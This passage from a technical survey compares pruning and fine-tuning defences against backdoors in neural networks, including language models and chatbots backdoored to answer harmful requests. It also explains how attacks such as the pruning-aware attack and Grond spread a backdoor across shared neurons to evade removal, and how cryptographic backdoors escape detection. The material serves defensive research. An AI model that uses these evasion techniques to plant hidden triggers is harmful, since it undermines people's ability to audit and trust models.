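4. Repeat the second and third steps 2,000 times, then delete the neurons whose mask values are below 0.2.

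The method needs little data because it learns only one mask per neuron. The network in the main experiment has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. Wu and Wang used 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Over six attacks, average ASR fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points. Fine-pruning with the same images left an average ASR of 21.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.00 points.

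ANP is sensitive to its settings. With ε at 0.4, taking ten steps towards the worst disturbance instead of one, which should improve the search, raised ASR on the Blended attack from 0.46% to 31.34%, even though ANP deleted 296 neurons instead of 233. With ε at 0.1, the same change lowered ASR from 65.19% to 0.90%. Wu and Wang think that a strong disturbance makes many ordinary neurons sensitive too, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. They suggest choosing the settings on a known attack, which helps only if the unknown attack behaves similarly.

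In 2026, Xu and colleagues re-tested ANP with a rule that a real defender could follow. They pruned as far as possible while clean accuracy on the defender's own images dropped by no more than two points. The attack still succeeded on about half of triggered inputs on average, and ANP removed the backdoor in 3 of 14 attempts. When they used Wu and Wang's fixed cut-off for the masks instead, two of eight networks collapsed.

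Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), a method from 2023, disturbs the network more drastically by making it forget its ordinary task. The defender first trains the network to get clean images wrong, a process called clean unlearning:

max over θ of L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights. The defender then learns masks that recover the lost accuracy, and deletes the neurons with low mask values. The premise is that unlearning the clean task exposes the neurons that serve the backdoor. The method needs only a small clean dataset. Its weakness is the damage it can do to the ordinary task, which was severe on a dataset with many classes.

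Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, also begin with clean unlearning, but they select neurons by how much their weights changed:

changeₖ = Σᵢ |θₖᵢ after unlearning − θₖᵢ before|

where θₖᵢ is the i-th weight of neuron k. They had compared clean unlearning with the unlearning of triggered images on four attacks, and the neurons that changed most in one also tended to change most in the other. In their measurements, clean unlearning mainly raised the neurons' activations on triggered images and had only a slight effect on activations on clean ones.

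After ranking the neurons, Lin and colleagues return to the original network and select the 15% of neurons that changed most. They then zero the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most. Sparing the other weights preserves accuracy. On the BadNets patch, clean accuracy was 80.94% after zeroing selected weights, compared with 69.53% after deleting whole neurons until ASR reached zero. They then fine-tune the network on clean data, which restores accuracy but also some of the backdoor. Across four attacks, ordinary fine-tuning brought ASR back to between 1.7% and 7.6%, while adding a penalty on large gradients held it between 1.4% and 2.6%. The procedure worked less well when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training data, perhaps because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less during unlearning.

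Lin and colleagues also used trigger-activated change to evaluate the rules, counting how many of each rule's top-ranked neurons were also among the most trigger-sensitive. Their own rule had the largest overlap at every proportion they tried, ahead of ANP, RNP and clean activation, but overlap alone does not show that the neurons produce the payload.

ANP, RNP and the weight-change rule all depend on gradients from clean data, so they can miss a neuron that outputs zero on clean inputs throughout the procedure. In the toy network, the backdoor neuron d = ReLU(2t − 1) receives −1 on every clean input. If ANP changes the bias by up to 40%, d still receives at most −0.6 and outputs zero. The loss therefore does not depend on d's mask, which stays at 1. Clean unlearning does not change d's weights either, so the weight-change rule ranks d last for removal, whereas fine-pruning would remove it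 first. In a larger network, changes in earlier layers might activate such a neuron. The methods' good results suggest that this happens, or that most of the backdoor neurons they removed were at least slightly active on clean inputs.

### Evidence in the weights and statistics

A defender who has no data at all can still examine the weights. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that a channel that detects a small trigger must change its output sharply when a few pixels change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. Computing it exactly for a channel deep in a network is hard, but there is a simple upper bound:

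Lipschitz constant of channel k in layer l ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

Here σ(W) is the most by which a layer's weights can stretch an input, and ‖wₖ‖ is the same quantity for the single channel. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so the defender only has to compare the values of ‖wₖ‖. Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) deletes a channel if

‖wₖ‖ > mean + u × standard deviation

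where the mean and standard deviation are those of its layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10. Over seven attacks, average ASR fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The threshold works only if backdoor channels are rare. Suppose a share s of a layer's channels have one high value and the rest have one low value. The high channels are then √((1 − s)/s) standard deviations above the mean, which is more than 3 only when s is below 10%. If the backdoor used a larger share of the layer, the rule would delete none of the backdoor channels. The best value of u also depends on the network. It was about 9 for VGG-16, a common design, but that value did not work on the others. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 or 4 in general, but a defender with no data cannot check whether the choice has ruined the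 network.

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) also looks for weights that are too large, but compares a filter's size with its contribution to clean accuracy. Weight decay shrinks weights that do not help the network, so a filter's size should indicate how much it contributes. A backdoor filter has extra weights for the trigger, which make it larger than its contribution to clean accuracy would predict. In plots of networks with six kinds of backdoor, most backdoor filters were larger than clean filters that mattered equally to the clean task. Some filters contributed to both the clean task and the backdoor.

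Their basic rule learns a mask for each filter by minimising

L(m ⊙ w) + λ × Σₖ mₖ‖wₖ‖

where the sum runs over all filters. The penalty pushes hardest on the largest filters, and the clean loss protects those that the ordinary task needs. A silent neuron has no such protection, so this rule can remove the toy neuron d.

The penalty alone worked against BadNets and against WaNet, which warps the image slightly. It failed on two more advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, because their backdoor filters can be small and hard to tell from redundant ones. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore added two steps. One trains a copy of the network to do badly on clean data while shrinking its weights, so that clean neurons shrink fastest and the backdoor stands out. The other identifies filters vital to clean accuracy and protects them from deletion. They report that the full method outperformed RNP on more than ten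 types of attack. It requires a small clean dataset and assumes that whoever trained the network used weight decay or something similar.

Backdoor neurons can also be identified by their pre-activations, the weighted sums before the ReLU. An ordinary neuron's pre-activations over many inputs roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* that a backdoor neuron's pre-activations form two bell curves, one for clean images and one for triggered images. They used this to derive two rules for finding these neurons, for defenders with different data.

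The first rule is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but does not know which examples are poisoned. It measures how far each neuron's distribution is from a single bell curve, using the differential entropy

H = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

where p(z) is the density of the pre-activations after rescaling them to a variance of 1. Among all distributions with that variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, about 1.42 in natural units. A mixture of two separate curves has less. The defender deletes neurons whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the average for their layer.

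The second rule needs a few clean images and a network with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations. During training, a batch normalisation layer records the mean and variance of each channel. If the training data contained poison, the records for backdoor neurons include the triggered images and differ from what the defender measures on clean images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For two normal distributions it is

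D = log(σ_rec/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_rec)²] ÷ (2σ_rec²) − ½

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and μ_rec and σ_rec are the recorded ones. The defender deletes the neurons with unusually high divergence.

This depends heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned. Suppose a backdoor neuron's pre-activations have mean 0 on clean images and mean 5 on triggered ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If 10% of the training data was poisoned, the recorded mean is 0.5, the variance is 3.25 and D is about 0.28. If 1% was poisoned, D is about 0.012, which is more than twenty times smaller and much easier to confuse with sampling error. Further training on clean data would also change the recorded mean and variance, and could hide the evidence of the backdoor without removing it.

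Both rules did well in Zheng and colleagues' tests with 10% poison. On CIFAR-10, average ASR over seven attacks was 2.5% with the entropy rule and 3.2% with the KL rule, and neither lowered clean accuracy by more than about half a point on average. The KL rule took 0.39 seconds, and ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. The hardest case was Refool, which disguises the trigger as a reflection in glass. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, Refool still had an ASR of 17.07% after the entropy rule and 23.79% after the KL rule. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because Refool's two bell curves lie closer together.

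### How the rules compare

| Rule | The defender deletes neurons that | Data needed | Can it select a neuron that is silent on clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | are least active on clean inputs | Clean data | Yes, among the first |
| Neural Cleanse | respond most to a reconstructed trigger | Clean data | Yes, if the reconstruction activates it |
| ANP | do most damage when disturbed | Clean data | Only if the disturbance switches it on |
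| RNP | get low masks in recovery after clean unlearning | Clean data | Only if unlearning switches it on |
| Weight change | change most during clean unlearning (only some of their weights go) | Clean data | Only if unlearning switches it on |
| CLP | have unusually large weights for their layer | None | Yes, if its weights are large |
| Magnitude | have larger weights than the clean task explains | Clean data | Yes |
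| Entropy | have two bell curves in their pre-activations | Poisoned training data | Yes |
| KL divergence | have records that disagree with clean data | Clean data and batch normalisation | Yes |

Results from different papers are a poor basis for ranking these rules. Zheng and colleagues tested fine-pruning on the Blended attack in both of their 2022 papers, starting from networks with identical clean accuracy and ASR. They report a final ASR of 3.24% in the paper on Lipschitz constants and 90.92% in the paper on pre-activations. The figure 90.92 also appears in the Lipschitz paper as the clean accuracy, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

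Lin and colleagues compared most of the rules under one protocol. They are not neutral, since one of the methods is their own, but they took the attack settings and the other defences' recommended configurations from BackdoorBench. The attackers poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defenders received 5% of the data, all clean. The table gives averages over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet.

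| Defence | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.29% | 91.34% | 99.19% | 56.22% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 34.75% | 92.13% | 40.94% | 55.63% |
| Fine-pruning | 54.67% | 91.84% | 65.11% | 52.12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 27.24% | 90.72% | 33.26% | 52.50% |
| ANP | 36.53% | 91.02% | 40.21% | 52.92% |
| CLP | 78.01% | 89.32% | 86.04% | 56.03% |
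| RNP | 29.28% | 88.99% | 0.02% | 32.24% |
| Weight change, then fine-tuning | 2.18% | 91.70% | 1.01% | 53.83% |

Fine-pruning ranks sixth of the seven defences by ASR on both datasets, behind plain fine-tuning and ahead of only CLP. It preserves clean accuracy well on CIFAR-10, but this is partly because one attack left the network with a clean accuracy of only 84.48%, which further training raised to 89.10%.

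The averages combine near-complete successes with near-complete failures. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced ASR to 0.04% on an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, but left it at 99.26% on Blended. Neural Cleanse did not change the Blended network, presumably because the trigger covers the whole image and no class had an unusually small mask. RNP had the lowest ASR on Tiny ImageNet, but it cut the network's clean accuracy by over two fifths, so few owners would accept the result.

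CLP did far worse here than in its own paper, where average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 2.81%. Lin and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of the original network, and they suspect CLP did worse because it computes its bound only for a convolution combined with batch normalisation. If they are right, a small change in network design can stop the rule from working.

Even results for the same attack can vary a good deal between studies. On the BadNets patch, Lin and colleagues report an ASR of 57.13% after fine-pruning and 1.48% after fine-tuning alone, so pruning appeared to make the outcome worse. In repeated runs by Xu and colleagues at the same poisoning rate, both methods succeeded every time. The gap between the methods in the table may therefore depend partly on the particular network and settings. The advantage of the weight-change method is too large and too consistent across attacks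 to dismiss for that reason, but researchers who did not design the method still need to confirm it.

Fine-pruning also works poorly on networks that locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried pruning thresholds from 10% to 90% on several such networks and found none that lowered ASR while keeping clean performance. On three of the networks, ASR fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50% to 70%, and by then the network had largely stopped working. For backdoors that make the network miss objects, more pruning raised ASR, probably because a damaged detector misses objects anyway.

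## Backdoors that share neurons with normal behaviour

Pruning can remove a backdoor only if some neurons matter a lot for the backdoor and little for ordinary inputs. Such neurons often exist when the attacker does nothing to avoid them, as in the road sign network of Gu and colleagues. But in the paper that proposed fine-pruning, Liu and colleagues trained networks in which the same neurons handle clean and triggered inputs, and pruning alone failed on all of them.

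### The pruning-aware attack

The pruning-aware attack, as Liu and colleagues call it, requires an attacker who controls training. The attacker leaves the backdoor no spare neurons, so the network has to produce the payload with the neurons it uses for ordinary inputs. The other neurons in the layer stay idle whether or not the trigger is present. A defender who prunes by clean activation deletes these idle neurons first, which changes neither clean accuracy nor ASR. These decoys don't look suspicious, because they have the same weights as in an honestly trained network, where they would also be dormant.

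In the face network, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. In the speech and traffic sign networks, only 3% to 15% of the channels were active. Compared with the ordinary attack, this attack lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points on faces and 0.2 points on speech. On traffic signs, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points, and the initial ASR was also lower, at 89.9% instead of 99.1%.

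When Liu and colleagues pruned the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before ASR dropped. On speech, the two fell together. Against the ordinary attack, pruning had reduced ASR to 13% while lowering clean accuracy by 4%, but the same reduction in ASR now lowered clean accuracy by 55%. On traffic signs, ASR stayed high while accuracy fell.

### One neuron with two jobs

Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could use neurons that are active on clean inputs, with the trigger either suppressing them or activating them more strongly than any clean input does. The second is possible because a ReLU neuron can output any number from zero upwards, so the backdoor can depend on how strongly the neuron activates as well as whether it does.

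A toy network with a single hidden neuron, h, shows how this works. On clean inputs, h is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The trigger adds 4 to h, and the class scores are

A = h

B = 1 − h

C = 2h − 3

C has the highest score only when h is above 3, which never happens on clean inputs.

| Input | h | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| Class B, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | B |
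| Class A, trigger | 5 | 5 | −4 | 7 | C |
| Class B, trigger | 4 | 4 | −3 | 5 | C |
| Any input, h deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | B |

Deleting h stops the payload but also leaves the network unable to distinguish A from B. A better selection rule would not help, because even a defender who knew the trigger and saw that h responds strongly to it would have nothing else to delete. Capping h at 1, which is not pruning, would stop the payload without affecting clean inputs.

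Unlike a silent neuron, h is active on clean inputs of class A, so the weights leading out of it receive gradients during fine-tuning. As in the toy network with the silent neuron, C gets a probability of about 9% on those inputs, so fine-tuning lowers the weight of 2 in C's score. If nothing else changes, the payload disappears once that weight is below 1.6. The trigger still adds 4 to h, though, so the network now classifies triggered inputs of class B as A. ASR is zero, but robust accuracy is only 50% if the two classes are equally common.

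A neuron's activity on clean inputs does not guarantee a useful gradient. Suppose C's score were 2h − 10 and the trigger added 12. The trigger would still work, but C's probability on clean inputs of class A would be about 0.009%, and the gradient on its weight would be a thousand times smaller.

### Fine-pruning against the new attack

Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to defeat the pruning-aware attack, because clean data activates the neurons that the backdoor uses. They tested fine-tuning both on its own and after pruning.

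| Network | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning alone | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Spoken digits | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% | 87.4% |

The traffic sign results support their reasoning, since fine-tuning alone left the ordinary attack with an ASR of 92.1% and the pruning-aware attack with 41.9%. On speech, however, fine-tuning alone did slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack (52.0%) than against the ordinary one (43.5%), which does not support it.

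On speech, the final ASR was 52.0% after fine-tuning alone and 0% when pruning came first. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claims that pruning removes only decoys from these networks and that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the attack. Perhaps the defender pruned past the decoys and damaged some of the shared neurons, and fine-tuning then repaired them only for the ordinary task. This would fit the fact that clean accuracy and ASR fell together during pruning.

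### Is fine-pruning always the best choice?

To compare the defences, Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus ASR, and the attacker's is the negative of that. These are the defender's utilities for the speech network:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555 | 0.988 − 0.520 = 0.468 |
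| Fine-pruning | 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968 | 0.986 − 0.000 = 0.986 |

Fine-pruning has the higher utility in both columns, so defenders should choose it whichever attack they face. An attacker who expects fine-pruning does best with the ordinary attack, which still leaves the defender with a utility of 0.968. The result does not depend on weighting accuracy and ASR equally, since fine-pruning lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and ASR by more than 40.

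The same calculation for traffic signs also favours fine-pruning over fine-tuning alone, by 0.585 to −0.064 against the ordinary attack and by 0.508 to 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. On faces the two defences are practically tied, with fine-tuning alone ahead by only 0.001 against the pruning-aware attack.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that fine-pruning is always the defender's best strategy is based on only two attacks. The ordinary attack ignores defences, and the pruning-aware attack targets only pruning. Neither is adapted to fine-pruning, so the matrix cannot show how well fine-pruning would work against an attack that is.

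Fine-tuning continues training from weights that the attacker has chosen. If those weights lie near a set that fits clean data well and still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may settle there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no guarantee that an attacker could not find such a starting point. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, because enough noise would amount to training from scratch and erase the backdoor, but they did not know how much was needed.

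### Later attacks

Some later backdoors resist pruning even though they were not designed to. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose a new target class for every input. A second network generates a faint trigger for each image and chosen class. At a 10% poisoning rate, ASR was at least 99.7% on four image datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most one point. When Doan and colleagues pruned dormant neurons, ASR fell considerably less than clean accuracy at every pruning ratio. They present this as a test of fine-pruning but describe only the pruning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would have removed the backdoor.

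In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to hide a backdoor in a network's weights. They first tested 12 older attacks against nine pruning and fine-tuning defences, and every attack failed against at least one defence. Even attacks with invisible triggers left a few neurons that responded to the trigger far more strongly than the others did. Their attack, Grond, spreads the backdoor over many neurons so that none stands out. Its trigger is a faint pattern containing features of the target class, which the network already uses for ordinary images. Like the pruning-aware attack, Grond requires control of training.

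The table compares Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 with that of the BadNets patch and DFBA, an attack that puts the whole backdoor into one neuron per layer. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights.

| Defence | BadNets | DFBA | Grond, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.04% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 43.96% | 10.10% | 94.28% |
| Fine-pruning | 71.71% | 0.03% | 99.73% |
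| ANP | 1.06% | 9.55% | 94.01% |
| CLP | 49.02% | 9.57% | 87.89% |
| RNP | 13.82% | 0.90% | 85.22% |
| FT-SAM | 2.84% | 5.24% | 80.07% |

Seven of the 12 older attacks also survived fine-pruning with an ASR above 60%, but Grond is unusual because it survived all nine defences. DFBA was easy to remove by pruning because its backdoor was concentrated in so few neurons, although two fine-tuning defences that the table omits left its ASR at 100%.

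Xu, Liu and colleagues also pruned using the real trigger, deleting the neurons with the largest trigger-activated change. For ten of the older attacks, some cut-off removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. For Grond, deleting the most sensitive neurons lowered clean accuracy, much as deleting h does in the toy network. This is stronger evidence of shared neurons than the failure of any practical defence, because the defence might have picked the wrong neurons.

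In another test, they added noise to the weights and biases of the batch normalisation layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, while ASR rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. This resembles the stronger defence Liu and colleagues had suggested, but without the fine-tuning afterwards. The test therefore does not show whether noise and fine-tuning together would work.

Spreading the backdoor was essential to Grond's survival under FT-SAM. On InceptionNeXt, a newer network design, Grond's attack success rate after FT-SAM was 92.02%, compared with 2.37% when the part of the attack that spreads the backdoor was removed.

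Grond is easier to notice outside the weights. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), two of whom also helped design Grond, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images, in a network's internal representations and in its weights. No family of attacks left small traces in all three places. Grond left small traces in the weights, but the family it belongs to changed the images more than most. This helps a defender who can screen incoming images, but not one who has only the weights and clean data. Grond was also less reliable on harder tasks. At the higher of two poisoning rates, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.9% on CIFAR-10 but 58.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

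Tests of other recent attacks have been weaker. *IU* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD mostly lowered the ASR of its imperceptible triggers by less than 5%. But Xu, Xu and Zhu found that the same three methods almost never worked on older attacks with faint, image-wide triggers, so the result does not show that the new attack is especially hard to remove.

The trade-off between ASR and ordinary performance also appears in networks that generate data. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested fine-pruning on a backdoored model that generates graphs representing small molecules. ASR was 95% after pruning 10% of the network, 67% after pruning 20% and 54% after pruning 30%. Pruning 30% also reduced the share of valid outputs to 86% when the trigger was absent.

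### How defenders have responded

If the backdoor shares its neurons with the ordinary task, a defender can try to change what those neurons do instead of deleting them. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the trigger's effect on the next-to-last layer from clean data. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that would send every clean input to that class:

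minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (aᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean input i

Here aᵢ is the layer's activations on input i, and wₖ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. An unusually small shift suggests that k is the attacker's target. The defender then fine-tunes the network to give the correct answer both with and without the shift. Iwahana and colleagues also tried using the estimated shift to choose which neurons to prune, but fine-tuning worked better.

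Across six attacks, their method reduced average ASR to 2.43% on CIFAR-10 and 2.39% on a traffic sign dataset, while clean accuracy fell by 1.49 and 0.29 points. Fine-pruning left average ASR at 19.57% and 65.36%. SAU, an existing fine-tuning defence, reached a lower ASR than their method on both datasets, but with somewhat lower clean accuracy. All six attacks date from 2021 or earlier. The main experiments did not include Grond, so they do not show whether the method works when an attacker deliberately spreads the backdoor.

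*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* tests its defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and trains the backdoor to evade it. The defender responded by lowering an angle threshold from 50 to 20 degrees. This constrained the attacker so tightly that the backdoor failed even before any defence was applied, with an ASR of at most 5.5%. The result is encouraging, but the defence's own designers devised the attack, and an outside attacker might find a better way around the defence.

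### What theory rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. This partly answers whether a future defence could catch every backdoor, which experiments cannot settle. One construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The payload appears only if the input contains a valid signature, so a defender who can only query the model has no practical way to find a trigger.

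In a second construction, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even if the defender can see the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) notes that this construction applies to random-feature models, which are simple learners that compute random features of the input and learn how to combine them. It does not show that every kind of deep network can hide a backdoor this way.

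A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from random self-reducibility, the property that the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. For a linear function f and a random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender can evaluate an input x that may contain a trigger by querying the model on x + r and on r, where r is random, instead of on x. Each query looks random by itself, so neither is likely to set off a backdoor, and the defender doesn't need to know whether the model has one.

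Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for two kinds of backdoor mitigation, neither of which needs access to the weights. Global mitigation removes all backdoors from a model if the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one in which a few wave-like components account for much of the function. Local mitigation corrects the answer for a particular input with high probability and takes less computation. These guarantees depend on the structure of the true task, and it is far from clear that recognising faces or writing text has the necessary structure.

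Kaneko proves that if an attacker can easily install a backdoor using only the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can feasibly learn the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. Training on the poisoned data teaches the model this rule, and the defender could run the same training. The proof does not cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

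Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers, and the trigger rule depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the sequence, the attacker's models learned the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When the key involved all the positions, both sides did no better than chance.

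The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, but a defender with only the weights and clean data has none. Kaneko therefore also tried generating them with an existing method for reconstructing triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but when the trigger required ten pieces to appear together, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples.

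## Pruning backdoors out of language models

Researchers designed most pruning defences for image classifiers, in which a dormant neuron outputs exactly zero and the payload is a wrong label. In language models, neurons are almost never completely inactive, attention heads can also carry the trigger's effect, and the payload may be a page of text. The best reported results come from a method that selects neurons by their response to a trigger rather than by dormancy.

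### What "dormant" can mean in a transformer

SiLU, a common smooth activation function in language models, fades towards zero as its input becomes more negative:

SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The SiLU activation function outputs −0.27 for an input of −1, −0.03 for −5 and −0.0005 for −10. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore still change a dormant SiLU neuron's weights, though only very slowly, whereas it can't change those of a silent ReLU neuron.

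The MLP layers of these models are also usually gated. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input, a gate g and a value u, and outputs

h = SiLU(g) × u

The output h is close to zero if either factor is. It can also be negative, so a neuron that is always active may still have a plain average of zero across inputs. A workable definition is that a neuron is dormant if the average of |h| over clean text is below the chosen cut-off.

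Even this definition doesn't separate backdoor neurons from useful ones that are rarely active. A neuron that fires strongly on one token in ten thousand has a tiny average activation, and it might respond to a trigger, a rare language or an unusual piece of programming syntax. A defender who tests the pruned model only on everyday English would not notice the loss of those rarer abilities.

Kumar (2026) points out in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that most neurons in a language model also respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that helps produce the payload therefore probably has other functions too, like the shared neuron in the second toy network.

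Attention heads have no real equivalent of dormancy. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so every head attends to something. Researchers who prune heads therefore rank them by how much they matter to the clean task.

### Pruning attention heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune without knowing the trigger. Despite the title, they tested BERT, a small transformer that classifies text instead of writing it. The model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor was meant to make it label negative reviews as positive. One trigger was a rare sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and the other was a style imitating the Bible or poetry. Neither contains a suspicious word that a filter could catch.

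Their gradient method first fine-tunes the suspect model on clean reviews and then scores each head:

importance = sum over batches of ‖∂L/∂W_key‖

Here L is the clean loss and W_key is a weight matrix that helps determine where the head attends. A low score means small changes to these weights hardly affect the clean task. The defender deletes the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time until accuracy on held-out clean reviews drops below 85%, then restores the most important heads from the last step. Finally, the defender deletes the chosen heads from the original model and fine-tunes it.

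A variant also penalizes large weights during fine-tuning. The layer-wise method deletes the heads with the lowest variance, from 20% of them in early layers to 80% in deep ones. The random method builds an ensemble of models with different heads missing. The "reinforcement learning" method usually deletes the head with the lowest variance but sometimes picks one at random. The Bayesian method deletes the heads with the lowest uncertainty, which it estimates by randomly switching off parts of the network.

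| Method | ASR, sentence structure | ASR, style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Gradient | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient with penalties | 33.62% | 31.56% |
| Layer-wise variance | 37.35% | 33.01% |
| Random ensemble | 37.54% | 32.31% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian | 37.37% | 29.52% |

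The gradient method did best on the sentence-structure trigger, and reinforcement learning did best on the style trigger. Clean accuracy stayed between about 91% and 93% for every method. But a defender could get most of the benefit without pruning, by fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. The best pruning method beat this by 1.6 points on one trigger and 0.1 on the other, while the higher-rate results had a spread of almost 4 points.

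Chapagain and colleagues also give no ASR for a model without a backdoor. That rate would not be zero, because rewriting a review in the style of the Bible can obscure whether the reviewer liked the film. Some of the remaining 28% to 32% may therefore be ordinary error.

Pruning heads has been more informative as a way to test what causes the payload. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied BERT models in which a word such as "entirely" turns a favourable film review into a negative one. In one head, most tokens of a clean review attended mainly to "brilliant". When the trigger was present, they attended to "entirely" instead. Lyu calls this drifting, and defines a head as focused on token t if

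(number of tokens whose largest attention weight is on t) ÷ (number of tokens) > α

in a large enough share of sentences, where α is a chosen cut-off. A head drifts if its focus moves to the trigger. Heads that normally focused on emotive words, on separators and on other words all did this.

A head could attend to the trigger without affecting the answer, so Lyu deleted the drifting heads. Accuracy on triggered reviews improved, and Lyu concludes that drifting is the main cause of the misbehaviour. An attack from the same dissertation, which trains some heads to concentrate on the trigger, reached a higher ASR with fewer poisoned examples. Together, these results are good evidence that heads carry much of the trigger's effect in BERT, though deleting heads does not measure how much the MLP layers contribute. Identifying the drifting heads this way requires the trigger, so the deletion experiment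 is not a defence.

### DeCNIP: finding neurons with a substitute trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCNIP, a method for chatbots with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Without knowing the trigger, DeCNIP searches for a string that has the same effect.

The search relies on a pattern they saw inside two such models. In the first layer, a harmful request with the trigger looked much like the same kind of request without it. By the last layers, it looked more like a harmless request. The trigger apparently stops the model from treating the request as harmful. DeCNIP then works as follows:

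1. Put three neutral tokens in front of each of 50 harmful requests. Replace them step by step so that the model's output becomes more like its output on harmless requests. Keep the strings that make the model comply often enough.
2. Record each neuron's average activation on harmless requests, on harmful requests, and on harmful requests with the strings. The mean of the first two averages is A_normal, and the third is A_trig.
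3. Select the neurons that the strings activate much more strongly, and those whose activation changes sign.
4. Multiply the weights of the selected neurons by a damping factor α, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

A neuron counts as over-activated if A_normal and A_trig are both positive and

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) ÷ A_normal > λ

It counts as sign-flipped if

A_trig × A_normal < 0 and |A_trig − A_normal| > η

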